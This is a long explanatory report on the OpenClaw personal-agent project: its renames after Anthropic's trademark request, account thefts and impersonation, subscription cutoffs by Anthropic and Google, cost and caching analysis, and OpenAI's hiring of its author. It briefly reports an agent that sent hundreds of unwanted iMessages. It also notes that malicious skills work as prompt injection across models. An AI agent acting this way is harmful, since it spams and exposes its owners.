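A trademark identifies who made a product. In the United States, the central test for infringement is likelihood of confusion, or whether ordinary buyers would probably mistake the source of one product for that of another. Secure Your Trademark says to compare the names' appearance, sound, meaning and overall commercial impression. People often hear a name before they see it, so a different spelling may not help. The firm cites earlier disputes in which CRESCO was too close to KRESSCO and ENTELEC to INTELECT. Buyers also rarely see two names side by side, so the names can be too similar even if an attentive reader could tell them apart.

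Trademark owners object to similar names because tolerating them can weaken the trademark. If several companies sell similar software under names that sound like Claude, customers would find it harder to tell who made it, and Anthropic would find it harder to stop the next company. This gives an owner a reason to object early, but it doesn't require a new name within days.

Anthropic's own trademark guidelines are stricter. They require permission before anyone uses its marks, and they forbid altering the marks or implying that Anthropic sponsors, endorses or is affiliated with a product. The guidelines define the marks broadly, as names, logos, brand elements and anything else Anthropic uses to identify its products. That breadth may have mattered in this case because, according to The AI Report's *Clawdbot Rebrands to Moltbot Following Anthropic Trademark Request*, the request cited an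 Anthropic mascot called Clawd as well as the name Claude. The AI Report is a weak source that aggregates other outlets' news, but if it is right, Steinberger's agent had exactly the same name as a mascot Anthropic already used.

Anthropic has since had trouble with the same test. In October the US trademark office issued an initial refusal of Anthropic's application for "Claude Mythos", the name of one of its models, because of likely confusion with an existing registration, as Law360 reported in *Anthropic Can't Get 'Claude Mythos' TMs Yet, USPTO Says*. In November a software company called Mythos sued Anthropic over the name, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Mythos Infringes Software Co.'s TM, Suit Says*. Neither dispute is settled, but they make Steinberger's mistake seem less like a result of inexperience.

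### Whether the request was reasonable

Anthropic had a good case that people would confuse the names Clawdbot and Claude, which sounded nearly the same. Both belonged to AI software, and many users ran Clawdbot on Claude. The Lex Fridman Podcast's human-typed transcript repeatedly gives the project's name as "ClaudeBot". The hosts of TBPN, who admired Steinberger, told him on air that there was "obvious confusion" and that Anthropic could hardly let it continue. The products were also similar. Casey Newton, who discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, writes in Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot* that Clawdbot resembled Claude Code in many ways, including its installation in a terminal and its ability to write code.

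Such confusion could have harmed users. Someone who took Clawdbot for an Anthropic product might have assumed that Anthropic had tested its defaults and would fix its flaws, and so given it an inbox and passwords. Criminals already exploit trust in the Claude name. Sophos's *Donuts and beagles fake Claude site spreads backdoor* describes a site that offered a product called "Claude-Pro Relay" and installed a program that gave outsiders access to the victim's computer. Steinberger was not impersonating Anthropic, but fake Claude products become harder to spot as more unofficial products use similar names.

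However, Clawdbot was a free hobby project that brought Anthropic paying customers. Steinberger told TBPN that Claude Opus was his favourite model for the agent, "with quite a bit lead the best", and that this made the email sting. Critics called the request hostile to customers. Anthropic may also have asked for more than the similarity in sound required. Coding Beauty reports that the company apparently wouldn't accept "Clawbot" either, which drops the "d" that made the pun work. If so, Anthropic's position was hard to predict, since the name OpenClaw also contains "claw" and has drawn no reported objection.

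Anthropic's haste was the weakest part of its conduct. Axios' *Anthropic sues AI security firm Abnormal over logo* (2026) describes a much slower dispute with Abnormal, a security company that had redesigned its logo in 2025. By its own account, Anthropic contacted Abnormal shortly after the redesign, sent a formal demand in November, received another refusal in April and spoke to the company again in June. It sued in July. Steinberger had a few days before he heard that lawyers were uneasy. Some urgency was understandable, because his project was growing far faster than Abnormal and more people might be confused each day. But he was one person working from home, without Abnormal's staff or legal department, and he agreed to the change at once.

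Anthropic generally enforces its trademarks actively. According to GleanMark's *ANTHROPIC, PBC*, by spring 2026 the company had 28 current US marks, 13 of them registered, and had initiated all eight of its cases before the trademark office's appeal board. Its request to Steinberger fits this pattern and needs no special explanation.

### Accounts lost within seconds

When someone renames an account on X or GitHub, anyone can claim the old name. Steinberger knew this, so he had two browser windows open, one with the main X account and the other with an empty account ready to take over the old name. He renamed the main account, then switched windows to rename the empty one. In the about five seconds this took, someone using a script claimed the old name. The stolen account then promoted new cryptocurrency tokens and served malware.

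He then renamed his personal GitHub account by mistake. By the time he noticed, about 30 seconds later, a stranger had taken his personal username and was serving malware from it. On npm, the public registry from which many programmers install JavaScript software, he had reserved the account but not the main package name, and someone else took that name while he was uploading. This may have been the most dangerous loss, because a user who typed the obvious installation command could have received a stranger's program under the project's name, with whatever access the user meant to give the agent.

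The thieves had been watching for days. Traders had been posting about tokens in the project's Discord server roughly every half hour, although its rules banned talk of finance. Steinberger could barely find real messages among his notifications on X. He had treated the traders as a nuisance and didn't realise how good they were with automated tools. Friends at X and GitHub helped him recover. He told TBPN that the trouble on X lasted about twenty minutes, but later said that X needed about a day to set up a redirect. GitHub took a few hours, partly because the unusual request exposed bugs in its system.

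Other criminals copied the project without stealing anything from Steinberger. On 29 January, Malwarebytes's *Clawdbot's rename to Moltbot sparks impersonation campaign* (2026) described look-alike domains and a cloned GitHub repository that impersonated him. The cloned code was clean, but the danger was a supply-chain attack, in which criminals attract users with a harmless copy and later add malicious code in an update. TechRadar's *Moltbot is now OpenClaw* also said the quick name changes fuelled impersonation.

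Some of this would have happened anyway, because any program that gains tens of thousands of followers in days attracts fakes. The bogus "Clawdbot Agent" extensions for VS Code, for example, used the old name and did not depend on the renaming. But the renaming made fakes harder to recognise, because users that week expected the real project to have a new domain or repository, which would normally look suspicious.

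The change also took up Steinberger's time when he was the person best placed to fix OpenClaw's security flaws. Researchers were sending him many reports while he was looking for domains and recovering accounts. He says he was close to crying and nearly deleted the project. Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, attributes this partly to his having to act as his own legal and security team. Deleting the project would have been worse for users than any hijacked account, because their installed copies would have kept running with no one to send them fixes.

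### A second change, prepared in secret

Steinberger never liked the name Moltbot. He then thought of OpenClaw, and this time he had someone help him search for conflicting trademarks before he adopted the name. They found none. He also "called Sam" to ask whether the name was acceptable. He gives no surname on the podcast, but he almost certainly meant Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, because he told TechCrunch that he had asked OpenAI for permission. He doubted that OpenAI could claim the word "open" but wanted to be sure. About two weeks after the call, he announced that he was joining OpenAI.

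He then planned the change, in his words, "like a war game". He and a few contributors listed every name they had to reserve, created decoys, and watched X for any sign that the real name had leaked. He bought several domains and paid $10,000 for a business account on X, which let him claim the handle OpenClaw, unused since 2016. Codex took about ten hours to change the name throughout the code. He had asked GitHub to switch everything in a single step, but that didn't happen, so he renamed the GitHub accounts first. On 30 January almost everything worked.

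### The old domains, and a safer handover

Steinberger says he had to give Anthropic the old domains and could not redirect their visitors to the new site. After the transfer, anyone who followed an old link would get an error page, and he feared they would then search for the project and land on a malicious copy. He admits he didn't research the law closely, and it is unclear whether Anthropic made the ban on redirects a firm condition or he thought trademark law required it.

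Giving up the domains had a security benefit, because criminals could not buy them as long as Anthropic kept them registered. The problem was that visitors found no notice of where the project had moved. Anthropic could have put up a plain page for a few months, saying that the project was not its product and linking to the new address. This would have reduced the confusion Anthropic was worried about. An automatic redirect is harder for a trademark owner to accept, since the newcomer keeps drawing visitors through the disputed name, but a temporary one would have done Anthropic little harm.

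Steinberger says trademark rules prevented him from getting one domain, which someone used for a copy of the website that served malware. The transcript lists the domain as OpenClaw's current address, but the project owns that address, so he probably meant one containing the old name. If so, Anthropic could have tried to register it or let him hold it until the transfer.

None of this would have saved the accounts on X, GitHub and npm. To keep those, Steinberger needed time, secrecy and help from the platforms. TBPN's hosts said that staff at X could have made the switch internally. When he renamed the project again three days later, he faced the same thieves and kept his handles, which suggests how much preparation helped. He had also learned from his mistakes and had more helpers by then, so preparation may not explain the whole difference. Still, Anthropic could have given him a week,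 agreed to keep the plan quiet and contacted the platforms with him, and the first change would probably have gone much better.

Several parties share responsibility for the thefts. Steinberger renamed the wrong GitHub account and forgot a package, and the platforms released valuable names with no waiting period. Anthropic determined how quickly the project had to be renamed, though no public evidence indicates that it knew thieves were waiting.

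### Whether Anthropic raised safety

In all his public comments about the emails, Steinberger has described Anthropic's objection as being about the name. The project's announcement called it "trademark stuff", and news reports from that week describe it the same way. No public account mentions exposed gateways, the missing sandbox or any other security issue as part of the request. The emails are not public, so they may contain more than Steinberger has disclosed, and Anthropic's staff may have raised security with him separately.

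A trademark would have given Anthropic little power over safety, since Steinberger could have changed the name and kept every setting. Anthropic had more influence through its control of subscription logins. Its guidelines forbid uses of its marks that could damage its reputation, and an agent with open gateways and a name that sounded like Claude might well have broken this rule. But no account of the emails suggests that Anthropic relied on it.

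## Anthropic and Google restrict subscription access

Many users had connected OpenClaw to a flat-rate Claude plan, and on 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped covering that use. In February, Google had suspended subscribers who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its AI coding tool. Both companies said that outside tools were straining their capacity, and both continued to sell the same models to OpenClaw users who paid by the token.

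### Anthropic's rules before April

The rule against this use predated OpenClaw. Anthropic's consumer terms had barred unauthorised third-party tools since at least February 2024, according to HEAL Security (2026), but Anthropic had rarely enforced this ban. In November 2025, the month OpenClaw first appeared, Anthropic also told developers not to apply Claude subscription rate limits to their own products without approval, in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude.

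In early 2026 Anthropic began to enforce the rule by technical means. *Anthropic Had Just Promised Free Agent Credits, and Two Hours Later It Backed Out* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, describes a server change that suddenly cut off OpenClaw and the coding tools OpenCode, Cline and RooCode. VentureBeat calls the method client fingerprinting, in which the server recognises a program by the characteristics of its requests. The block on OpenClaw must have been incomplete or temporary, because OpenClaw was still sending traffic through subscriptions when Anthropic cut it off in April.

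*The End of the Claude Subscription Hack* suggests why Anthropic objected to outside programs that posed as Claude Code. The programs' unusual traffic triggered Anthropic's abuse filters. They also lacked Claude Code's diagnostic reporting, so Anthropic struggled to trace errors that users blamed on Claude. The article adds that Anthropic had already caught people using Claude Code for intrusion and ransomware, and disguised programs presumably make such attackers harder to spot. This comes closest to a safety argument for the blocks, but Anthropic did not use it when it announced the April cutoff.

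In February, Anthropic extended its written rule. According to Engineer's Codex, the Claude Code documentation now barred using tokens from Free, Pro or Max accounts "in any other product, tool, or service". The November wording had addressed only developers, but the new wording, read literally, also covered individuals who used their own tokens in OpenClaw. After an outcry, Anthropic said that nothing was changing, so subscribers could reasonably have concluded that private use was still allowed.

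On 27 March, Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) said that Anthropic was limiting Pro and Max subscribers' access to its models in open agent platforms, and explained how to move an agent to an open-weight model. Hugging Face hosts such models, so it had an interest in users switching to them.

### The cutoff of 4 April

Late on Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, announced on X that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover third-party tools such as OpenClaw from noon Pacific time the next day. The email to subscribers, which firloop posted on the discussion site Hacker News in *Tell HN*, also gives the date as 4 April. InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026), whose reporter saw the email, gives the same date. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw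 for Claude subscribers* (2026) gives 5 April, perhaps because it was already Saturday in Germany when Cherny wrote "tomorrow".

Subscribers therefore had less than a day's formal notice, but Steinberger knew earlier. *Anthropic is removing OpenClaw from its Claude subscriptions*, published by heise online, reports that he and Dave Morin, an investor and OpenClaw colleague, had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change. By their own account, they delayed it by one week.

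Subscribers could still use OpenClaw with their Claude login if they turned on "extra usage", which Anthropic bills by use and separately from the plan, or they could switch to an API key. Anthropic also offered each subscriber a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, which had to be claimed by 17 April, and discounts of up to 30% on extra usage bought in advance. Subscribers who preferred to leave could get a refund. The policy applied to every third-party harness, but Anthropic began with OpenClaw and said it would extend enforcement to the others in the following weeks.

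Cherny explained that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". In the email, Anthropic wrote that the tools put "an outsized strain on our systems" and that it had to prioritize customers using its core products.

### Google suspends Antigravity users

Antigravity is a programming tool in which Google's Gemini models write and run code. Google includes it in paid plans such as AI Ultra, which costs $250 a month. Some subscribers gave OpenClaw the login token from Antigravity, which let their agents run on Gemini under the flat fee. From mid-February, Google cut many of them off, citing a breach of the terms of service in the error message.

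Varun Mohan, who runs Antigravity, said on X that Google had needed to shut off the accounts quickly because a "massive increase in malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for other customers. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that in many cases over 90% of an account's traffic was passing through other software instead of Antigravity itself. Google has not published the data. "Malicious" was a harsh word for paying customers who had connected a popular program, and Mohan conceded in the same post that some of them hadn't known they were breaking the terms.

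Subscribers say Google gave them no warning. One of them wrote in *Gemini API Access Disabled (403 ToS) After Using OpenClaw Agent*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that Google Cloud's staff sent them to Google One, the subscription service, which sent them back to Google Cloud. Another subscriber posted a chat in French in which he asked Google support whether he could safely use OpenClaw with his Ultra account, because he had read about bans. The support agent said he could and advised him on how OpenClaw should space out its requests.

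*[Urgent] Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity* (2026) argues that neither the terms nor the marketing specified which programs customers could use, and proposes a temporary restriction as a first penalty. Google already had rate limits, so it could have slowed these accounts down while it wrote to their owners. The title of another thread, *Account Suspended for Gemini CLI / Antigravity*, says the user had submitted the appeal form several times without a response.

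Some users said they had lost their whole Google account, including Gmail, but there is no good confirmation of this. Mohan and a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that Google had cut off only Antigravity. The best evidence that it went further is a screenshot, described by PiunikaWeb, of an email telling an OpenClaw user that Google had disabled the account for a policy violation. The email did not mention OpenClaw or name the policy, so the cause could have been something else. OECD's *Google Restricts and Suspends AI Ultra and Antigravity Users*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, repeats the users' claim, but its text is AI-generated from news reports and adds no evidence.

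Google's explanation still understated the restrictions. Several users reported losing access to Gemini CLI, a separate command-line tool, as well as Antigravity. One Ultra subscriber who had lost both could still use Gemini in a browser, which suggests that Google had blocked programmatic access to Gemini but left the rest of that subscriber's account alone.

On 27 February Google announced that it was reinstating everyone it had restricted for using third-party tools. Mohan had earlier offered reinstatement only to users who qualified. Google kept the rule against these tools and finally made it explicit. Its FAQ listed Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode as prohibited with an Antigravity login and directed their users to get an API key through AI Studio or Vertex, Google's services for developers. Google also promised clear steps for restoring accounts in future, but suspensions continued.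 *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?* includes one user's report of a new suspension after the reinstatement had begun, and *Request for Account Review* (2026) describes another in mid-April, after a user tried OpenCode.

### What an always-on agent costs

An OpenClaw agent running for a full day can use the equivalent of $1,000 to $5,000 at API prices, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). A $200-a-month Max plan costs $6.67 a day, so such an agent would use 150 to 750 times what its owner paid. The Next Web gives no source for the range. The same numbers appear in a post on X by Aakash Gupta, an AI product manager whose line about the closing of the "all-you-can-eat buffet" was the source of the headline for Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*. Gupta gave them as what a single agent could use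 in a day, and reports of his post mention no bills or measurements to support them.

At Anthropic's prices, the agent would have to run almost constantly to use $1,000 of tokens in a day. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to AI Fire. (The Next Web lists prices three times as high, which seem to belong to an older Opus model.) Leaving aside output and discounts, $1,000 buys 200 million input tokens, enough for 2,000 calls of 100,000 tokens each, or one every 43 seconds, day and night. To reach $5,000, the agent would need to make one about every nine seconds. By contrast, OpenClaw's half-hourly heartbeat costs $24 a day at this price if each one carries the whole conversation history. That is more than three times the daily price of the plan, and the agent may have done nothing useful.

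Most actual bills were below Gupta's range. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst who considers himself a demanding user reports that OpenClaw cost him $25 to $50 a day once Anthropic began to charge for it. He used it for coding, document review and summaries of large archives. *AI agents are slot machines* reports a personal bill of about €2,000 for a week and close to €1,000 for the worst day, so a heavy user could reach the bottom of the range.

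Steinberger's own $1.3 million bill is the largest on record. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* (2026) reports that three people working on OpenClaw ran about 100 Codex agents for 30 days, at OpenAI's expense. That is roughly $435 per agent per day, less than half of Gupta's lower figure, though these were coding agents working on a large software project rather than personal assistants.

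A subscriber could not have used $5,000 worth of usage a day on a $200 plan, because Anthropic caps use over each five-hour window and each week. One subscriber in firloop's thread wrote that filling a window took about 10% of the weekly allowance, and another had just seen it take 20%. An agent that filled every window would use up its weekly allowance in about 50 hours at the first rate and 25 at the second.

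The most compute a $200 plan can provide is probably closer to $5,000 a month. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* traces that estimate to a Forbes report about Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool. An internal Cursor analysis had put the monthly figure for the previous year at $2,000, and a person who had seen other analyses gave Forbes the newer one. An agent using $1,000 a day would exhaust $5,000 in five days. The $5,000 figure appears in both the monthly and daily estimates, and someone may have confused them, though there is no proof of this.

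These are all retail prices, and Anthropic's own costs are lower. AI Productivity guesses that computing costs about a tenth of the API price, which would put the monthly loss on the heaviest possible subscriber at about $300 instead of $4,800. The site also reports that the average Claude Code user consumes about $6 a day at API prices and that 90% of users stay below $12.

| Whose use | Per day, at API prices | Per 30 days |
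|---|---|---|
| Average Claude Code user (AI Productivity) | $6 | $180 |
| Forrester's analyst, using OpenClaw | $25–50 | $750–1,500 |
| Most that a $200 Claude plan can provide (Forbes, in The Decoder) | about $167 | about $5,000 |
| One of Steinberger's coding agents (Tom's Hardware) | about $435 | about $13,000 |
| Gupta's hypothetical agent | $1,000–5,000 | $30,000–150,000 |

The top two rows are the most useful for judging Anthropic's decision. A flat $200 fee roughly covers the average person's usage at retail prices, but the Forrester analyst's assistant used four to eight times what the fee would buy. Anthropic could absorb a few such users but would have trouble with many. The Next Web cites an estimate of more than 135,000 running OpenClaw instances but doesn't say how many used a Claude subscription.

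### Prompt caching

Some harnesses also make the same work more expensive. A harness must resend the whole conversation at every step. Prompt caching lets the developer save the computation for text the model has already processed and reuse it on the next call, but only up to the first change in the text. If the harness changes a word near the start, the model must process everything after it again.

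Suppose an agent carries 100,000 tokens of context through 20 steps, and reusing cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. Ignoring the new text added along the way, the input costs $10 without caching (50 cents a step) and $1.45 with it (50 cents for the first step and 5 cents for each of the others). An Anthropic engineer quoted by Willison (2026) writes that the Claude Code team builds its entire harness around caching and treats a low rate of reuse as an incident. He adds that high rates help Anthropic offer more generous limits.

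OpenClaw did less to preserve cached text. In one logged session, it replaced an old command output with a short placeholder to save space. Because the change came early in the conversation, the reused text fell from about 180,000 tokens to 36,000, and the model had to process the rest again. *Prompt Caching as a First-Class Constraint in Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a fix that one of Claude Code's main authors sent to OpenClaw. Under the fix, OpenClaw would delete the most recent command outputs first when the history grows too long. This leaves the start of the conversation intact, although it removes recent material, which is usually the most relevant.

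The Decoder credits Cherny himself with the caching improvements in the OpenClaw release that followed the cutoff. These improvements lowered the bills of users who now had to pay by the token, and showed that much of the waste was fixable. Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about AI costs, argues that an outside harness can match the caching rates of a developer's own. Anthropic might therefore have set a technical standard for outside harnesses instead of excluding them from its subscription plans. In February, though, OpenClaw's caching settings worked only with an API key, not with a subscription login, according to OpenClaw's *Anthropic (Claude)*, so the project could not have met such a standard alone.

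### Capacity or competition

The restrictions are understandable because a flat-rate plan depends on most people using much less than the maximum, and an agent that runs overnight uses close to that maximum. If many subscribers connect one, the developer must raise prices, tighten everyone's limits or let the service slow down. According to Axios, Anthropic had already tightened its five-hour limits at peak times, so ordinary customers were affected by the shortage. Subscribers who connected agents were also breaking terms they had accepted.

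Critics replied that Anthropic was protecting its own agents. Steinberger accused the company of copying popular features into its closed harness and then locking out open source, and remarked, "Funny how timings match up". Anthropic had recently let users message Claude Code through Discord and Telegram, a feature that was one of OpenClaw's main attractions. Anthropic also sells Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, and in the April email it reminded subscribers that their plans still covered Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

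Anthropic's products have since become more like OpenClaw. Claude Tag works inside the chat service Slack and remembers a team's preferences. An Anthropic employee told Willison that a user can ask it once to watch for bug reports and fix them, and it will keep doing so for as long as the channel exists. With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the infrastructure for a customer's agent. In November it began privately testing a version that customers can host themselves, as announced in Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026). The media company Every replaced dozens of OpenClaw agents with Managed Agents because it was tired of repairing crashes and renewing expired logins, according to ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent's Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026). At least one customer therefore switched for reasons other than price.

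Steinberger's move to OpenAI may have made Anthropic and Google less willing to compromise, but it can't explain why the restrictions began. Anthropic's cutoff came seven weeks after he announced the move, but the company had written its rule and begun its technical blocks before he changed employers, and the early blocks also hit coding tools unrelated to him. Google's suspensions became news about a week after his announcement, and VentureBeat suggested that Google was cutting off a tool now tied to its main rival. However, Google's list of prohibited tools also included Anthropic's Claude Code.

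Better evidence comes from how Anthropic treated equally heavy use of its own tools. Subscribers in firloop's thread pointed out that Claude Code can repeat a task on a schedule, and one said he regularly used up a Max plan this way. Anthropic left this use under the flat fee. As Natural 20 argues, under a rule based purely on cost, Anthropic would have charged separately for all autonomous agents, including its own. The plans' existing limits also weaken the cost argument. Cherny has written that reprocessing a long conversation can consume a significant share of a subscriber's allowance, so a subscriber using a wasteful harness already bore some of the waste by reaching the limit sooner.

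Anthropic kept selling Claude to OpenClaw users and improved OpenClaw's code for them, which a company trying to destroy a competitor would be unlikely to do. Its conduct fits a company that was short of computing power and chose to reserve what it had for customers of its own products. Whatever the motive, the restriction gave those products a price advantage. Judging how much of the decision was necessity would require knowing how much of their allowance OpenClaw subscribers used compared with people who automated Claude Code, and what each group cost to serve. Anthropic has published neither figure. Google has not published comparable figures either, and its claim of degraded service is supported only by Mohan's statement.

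Google's enforcement deserves more criticism than Anthropic's. Anthropic gave customers a short warning, money towards the new price and a way to keep their agents running that afternoon. Google suspended people and called their use malicious before clarifying the rule. Steinberger responded by announcing that OpenClaw would drop support for Google. He gave Cherny some credit for reducing the impact on customers.

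### The agent's permissions did not change

A user who bought extra usage on 4 April could keep running the same agent, with the same access to files, passwords and the command line. OpenClaw's sandbox was still off by default. Neither the email nor Cherny's announcement mentioned sandboxes or approval for risky commands, and Anthropic did not require them for the paid routes. VentureBeat noted that Google had not presented its suspensions as a security matter either. The API key Google recommended would have connected the same agent to the same models.

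Higher prices may have reduced the risk a little by giving people who pay for every heartbeat a reason to run fewer of them, but they also gave people a reason to change models. The Forrester analyst switched his assistant from Claude to Kimi 2.5 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, and cut his costs by a factor of about 20. He kept his Claude plan for serious coding, and his assistant still had his personal history and files after the switch.

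A cheaper model may also be more vulnerable to prompt injection, although when Zhang and colleagues reworded malicious skills, the skills worked almost as often on Claude Opus 4.6 as on Kimi K2.5. Once a user switched away from Claude, Anthropic could no longer filter the agent's requests or suspend an account that was causing harm.

### Reversals, and the rules at the end of 2026

Anthropic tried to replace the April arrangement in May. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that the company announced paid plans would again support outside agents, with a separate monthly credit to pay for them. The credit would also have applied to the Agent SDK and to `claude -p`, a command that runs Claude Code once without a conversation. Both had drawn on the ordinary plan limits until then. The new plan was closer to the neutral rule that critics had asked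 for, because it would also have charged separately for some of Anthropic's own automation, but it angered subscribers too.

The credit was due to start on 15 June. According to Ifeng, Anthropic suspended the change two hours after announcing that it had taken effect. Anthropic told subscribers in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) that the SDK, `claude -p` and third-party apps still drew on their plan limits. On 7 October, it confirmed this for the SDK and `claude -p` and added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans.

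By the end of 2026, an OpenClaw user who wanted Claude had three routes:

- **API key:** Anthropic allows this and bills by the token. The October credits cover some of the cost for subscribers whose plans include them.
- **Claude Code on the user's own machine:** OpenClaw can pass requests to it through `claude -p`, and they count towards the plan's limits. OpenClaw warned users in June that Anthropic could change the billing at any time, and recommended an API key for shared automation.
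- **A Claude login placed directly in another harness:** In July, Pi, another coding agent, still warned its users that Anthropic billed this as extra usage, according to Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026).

Anthropic's written rules are stricter than this list suggests. Its legal terms, as worded in November, forbid outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own applications, sending requests through users' plan credentials, or collecting and storing those credentials. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce these rules without notice. The terms still let people sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, so the second route is the safer way to use a subscription. But Anthropic has not said whether an assistant that runs overnight counts as ordinary individual use, so OpenClaw's maintainers continue to rely on assurances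 from Anthropic staff.

Google kept its ban on using an Antigravity login in other tools after the February reinstatement, and anyone who wants to run OpenClaw on Gemini needs an API key. In June Google also closed the route through Gemini CLI for consumer plans, as The Register reports in *Bye-bye, Gemini CLI; Google's gone and swapped you for a closed-source AI*. Those subscribers had to move to Antigravity's command-line tool, while businesses with the right licence and customers with paid API keys could keep using Gemini CLI.

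## OpenAI, Microsoft and Chinese companies adopt the project

While Anthropic and Google were restricting OpenClaw users, OpenAI hired the project's author and let subscribers run their agents on ChatGPT plans. Microsoft, NVIDIA and several Chinese companies built their own products on OpenClaw's code, which its MIT licence allows without permission. Some of these products added safeguards, but OpenClaw itself still came with the sandbox off by default.

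### OpenAI hires Steinberger

OpenAI was already sponsoring OpenClaw when Steinberger announced his move. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had publicly praised the project at an AI summit that Cisco (2026) hosted in February. Steinberger had sold a company and needed the money less than most founders, but OpenClaw was costing him up to $10,000 a month in server bills. Roytburg reports that he had several offers and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, contacted him personally. He spent the week before his decision in San Francisco, where the major labs showed him unreleased research.

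The Information reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks with Steinberger and a few other OpenClaw maintainers. The talks covered a foundation to run the project, so the idea predated the later criticism. In his announcement, Steinberger mentioned only his own move, and it is unclear whether OpenAI hired any of the others.

Steinberger announced on his website on Saturday 14 February that he was joining OpenAI, and Altman confirmed it on X the next day (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Altman wrote that Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents" and that OpenAI expected this work to quickly become central to its products. Deccan Herald also reports that he would oversee ChatGPT 6.0 and later versions, but neither man's announcement supports this. Steinberger described his task more modestly, saying he wanted to build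 "an agent that even my mum can use".

Altman and Steinberger both promised that OpenClaw would remain open source under a foundation. Altman's reason was that "the future is going to be extremely multi-agent" and that OpenAI wanted to support open source as part of it (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw founder Peter Steinberger in push toward autonomous agents*, 2026). Steinberger wrote that the foundation would support even more models and companies.

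Only Steinberger mentioned safety. He wrote that an agent for his mother would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely", along with access to the latest models and research. The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents* paraphrases this as a need for more security research, which is more specific than what he wrote. Altman had reason to mention safety too. A user had recently reported that an OpenClaw agent with access to iMessage sent hundreds of unwanted messages, and China's industry ministry had warned that badly configured agents exposed their owners to cyberattacks and data breaches, according to *OpenClaw founder Steinberger joins OpenAI, open-source bot becomes foundation* (Shah, 2026). A short welcome post is unlikely to cover everything OpenAI considered, but the company's public case for the hire was about products and open source.

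Some of OpenClaw's admirers thought Steinberger was selling out by joining OpenAI. They had liked the project partly because it let people keep their assistant and its memory on their own hardware, away from the large AI companies. Steinberger replied that he did not want to build another company and that joining OpenAI was the fastest way to reach more people.

### ChatGPT subscriptions

By 20 February, OpenAI was allowing OpenClaw users to log in with a ChatGPT account. That day, Warner (2026) published a guide to the login on X and praised OpenAI for allowing it and saying so clearly. He had recorded the guide with a man who sets up OpenClaw for clients and who was repeatedly making the switch to OpenAI because of what Warner called Claude's ban. Some customers were therefore already moving to OpenAI because of Anthropic's February rule, six weeks before the cutoff in April.

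In mid-April, OpenClaw's documentation described the ChatGPT login as explicitly supported. Altman endorsed it on X on 2 May, writing, "you can sign in to openclaw with your chatgpt account now". The login was more than two months old by then, so he was publicising an existing policy, although many users probably first heard of it from him. The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend* instead treats it as a new policy and as OpenAI's answer to Anthropic.

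The Next Web puts the cost of running an OpenClaw agent with ChatGPT Plus at $23 a month, made up of $20 for the subscription and $3 for an optional hosted service that manages the agent. It estimates that the same agent would cost hundreds of dollars a month through the API. In The Next Web's view, OpenAI accepts that difference because OpenClaw had 3.2 million users who might become subscribers, much as mobile carriers once subsidised phones to sell contracts. OpenAI has not confirmed this reasoning, but it fits Altman's statement that personal agents would be central to the company's products.

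The plan's usage limits also reduce OpenAI's risk. Zed, which makes a code editor with its own AI agent, tells users that a ChatGPT login gives them the same usage as in Codex. Zed's access also shows that OpenAI did not reserve this permission for OpenClaw, whose author it had hired. After Altman's post, smaller developers who wanted to offer the same login in their own apps could find no official instructions and had to study how OpenClaw did it.

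OpenAI attached no visible safety conditions to the login. The Next Web warned that many people were still running old versions of OpenClaw with known vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI was now linking its brand and its customers' credentials to them. OpenAI could have accepted logins only from patched versions, but neither Altman's post nor OpenClaw's current login documentation mentions such a requirement. A modified copy could misreport its version number, but most people with outdated software just haven't updated it, and a refused login would have given them a strong reason to update.

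### Codex inside OpenClaw

OpenClaw's developers later handed part of the harness's work to OpenAI's Codex. Previously, OpenClaw ran the whole cycle of model calls and tool use itself. Their blog post *OpenAI Models in OpenClaw, Done Right* explains that Codex now runs this cycle by default whenever the agent uses an OpenAI model. Codex keeps the conversation's state, shortens the conversation when it grows too long, and edits files and runs commands with its own tools. OpenClaw still handles the chat apps, long-term memory, scheduled jobs and the owner's permission settings.

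The change improved safety and privacy in some ways. An agent now usually has to call a specific tool to send its owner a message, so text the model produces while working is less likely to end up in a group chat by accident. Each agent also has its own Codex folder, separate from the owner's personal Codex settings.

Codex can also hold risky actions for approval, and in some configurations an automatic reviewer can examine the requests. Such a control might have saved Summer Yue's emails, but owners must turn it on. By default, the agent works unattended, which the developers describe as the practical choice for automation on a user's own machine.

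OpenAI thus gained an influence over users' safety that a company supplying only a model does not have. It writes part of the program that runs commands on their computers, and improvements to Codex can reach OpenClaw users who never read a security guide. The OpenClaw project still decides the default, however.

### The OpenClaw Foundation

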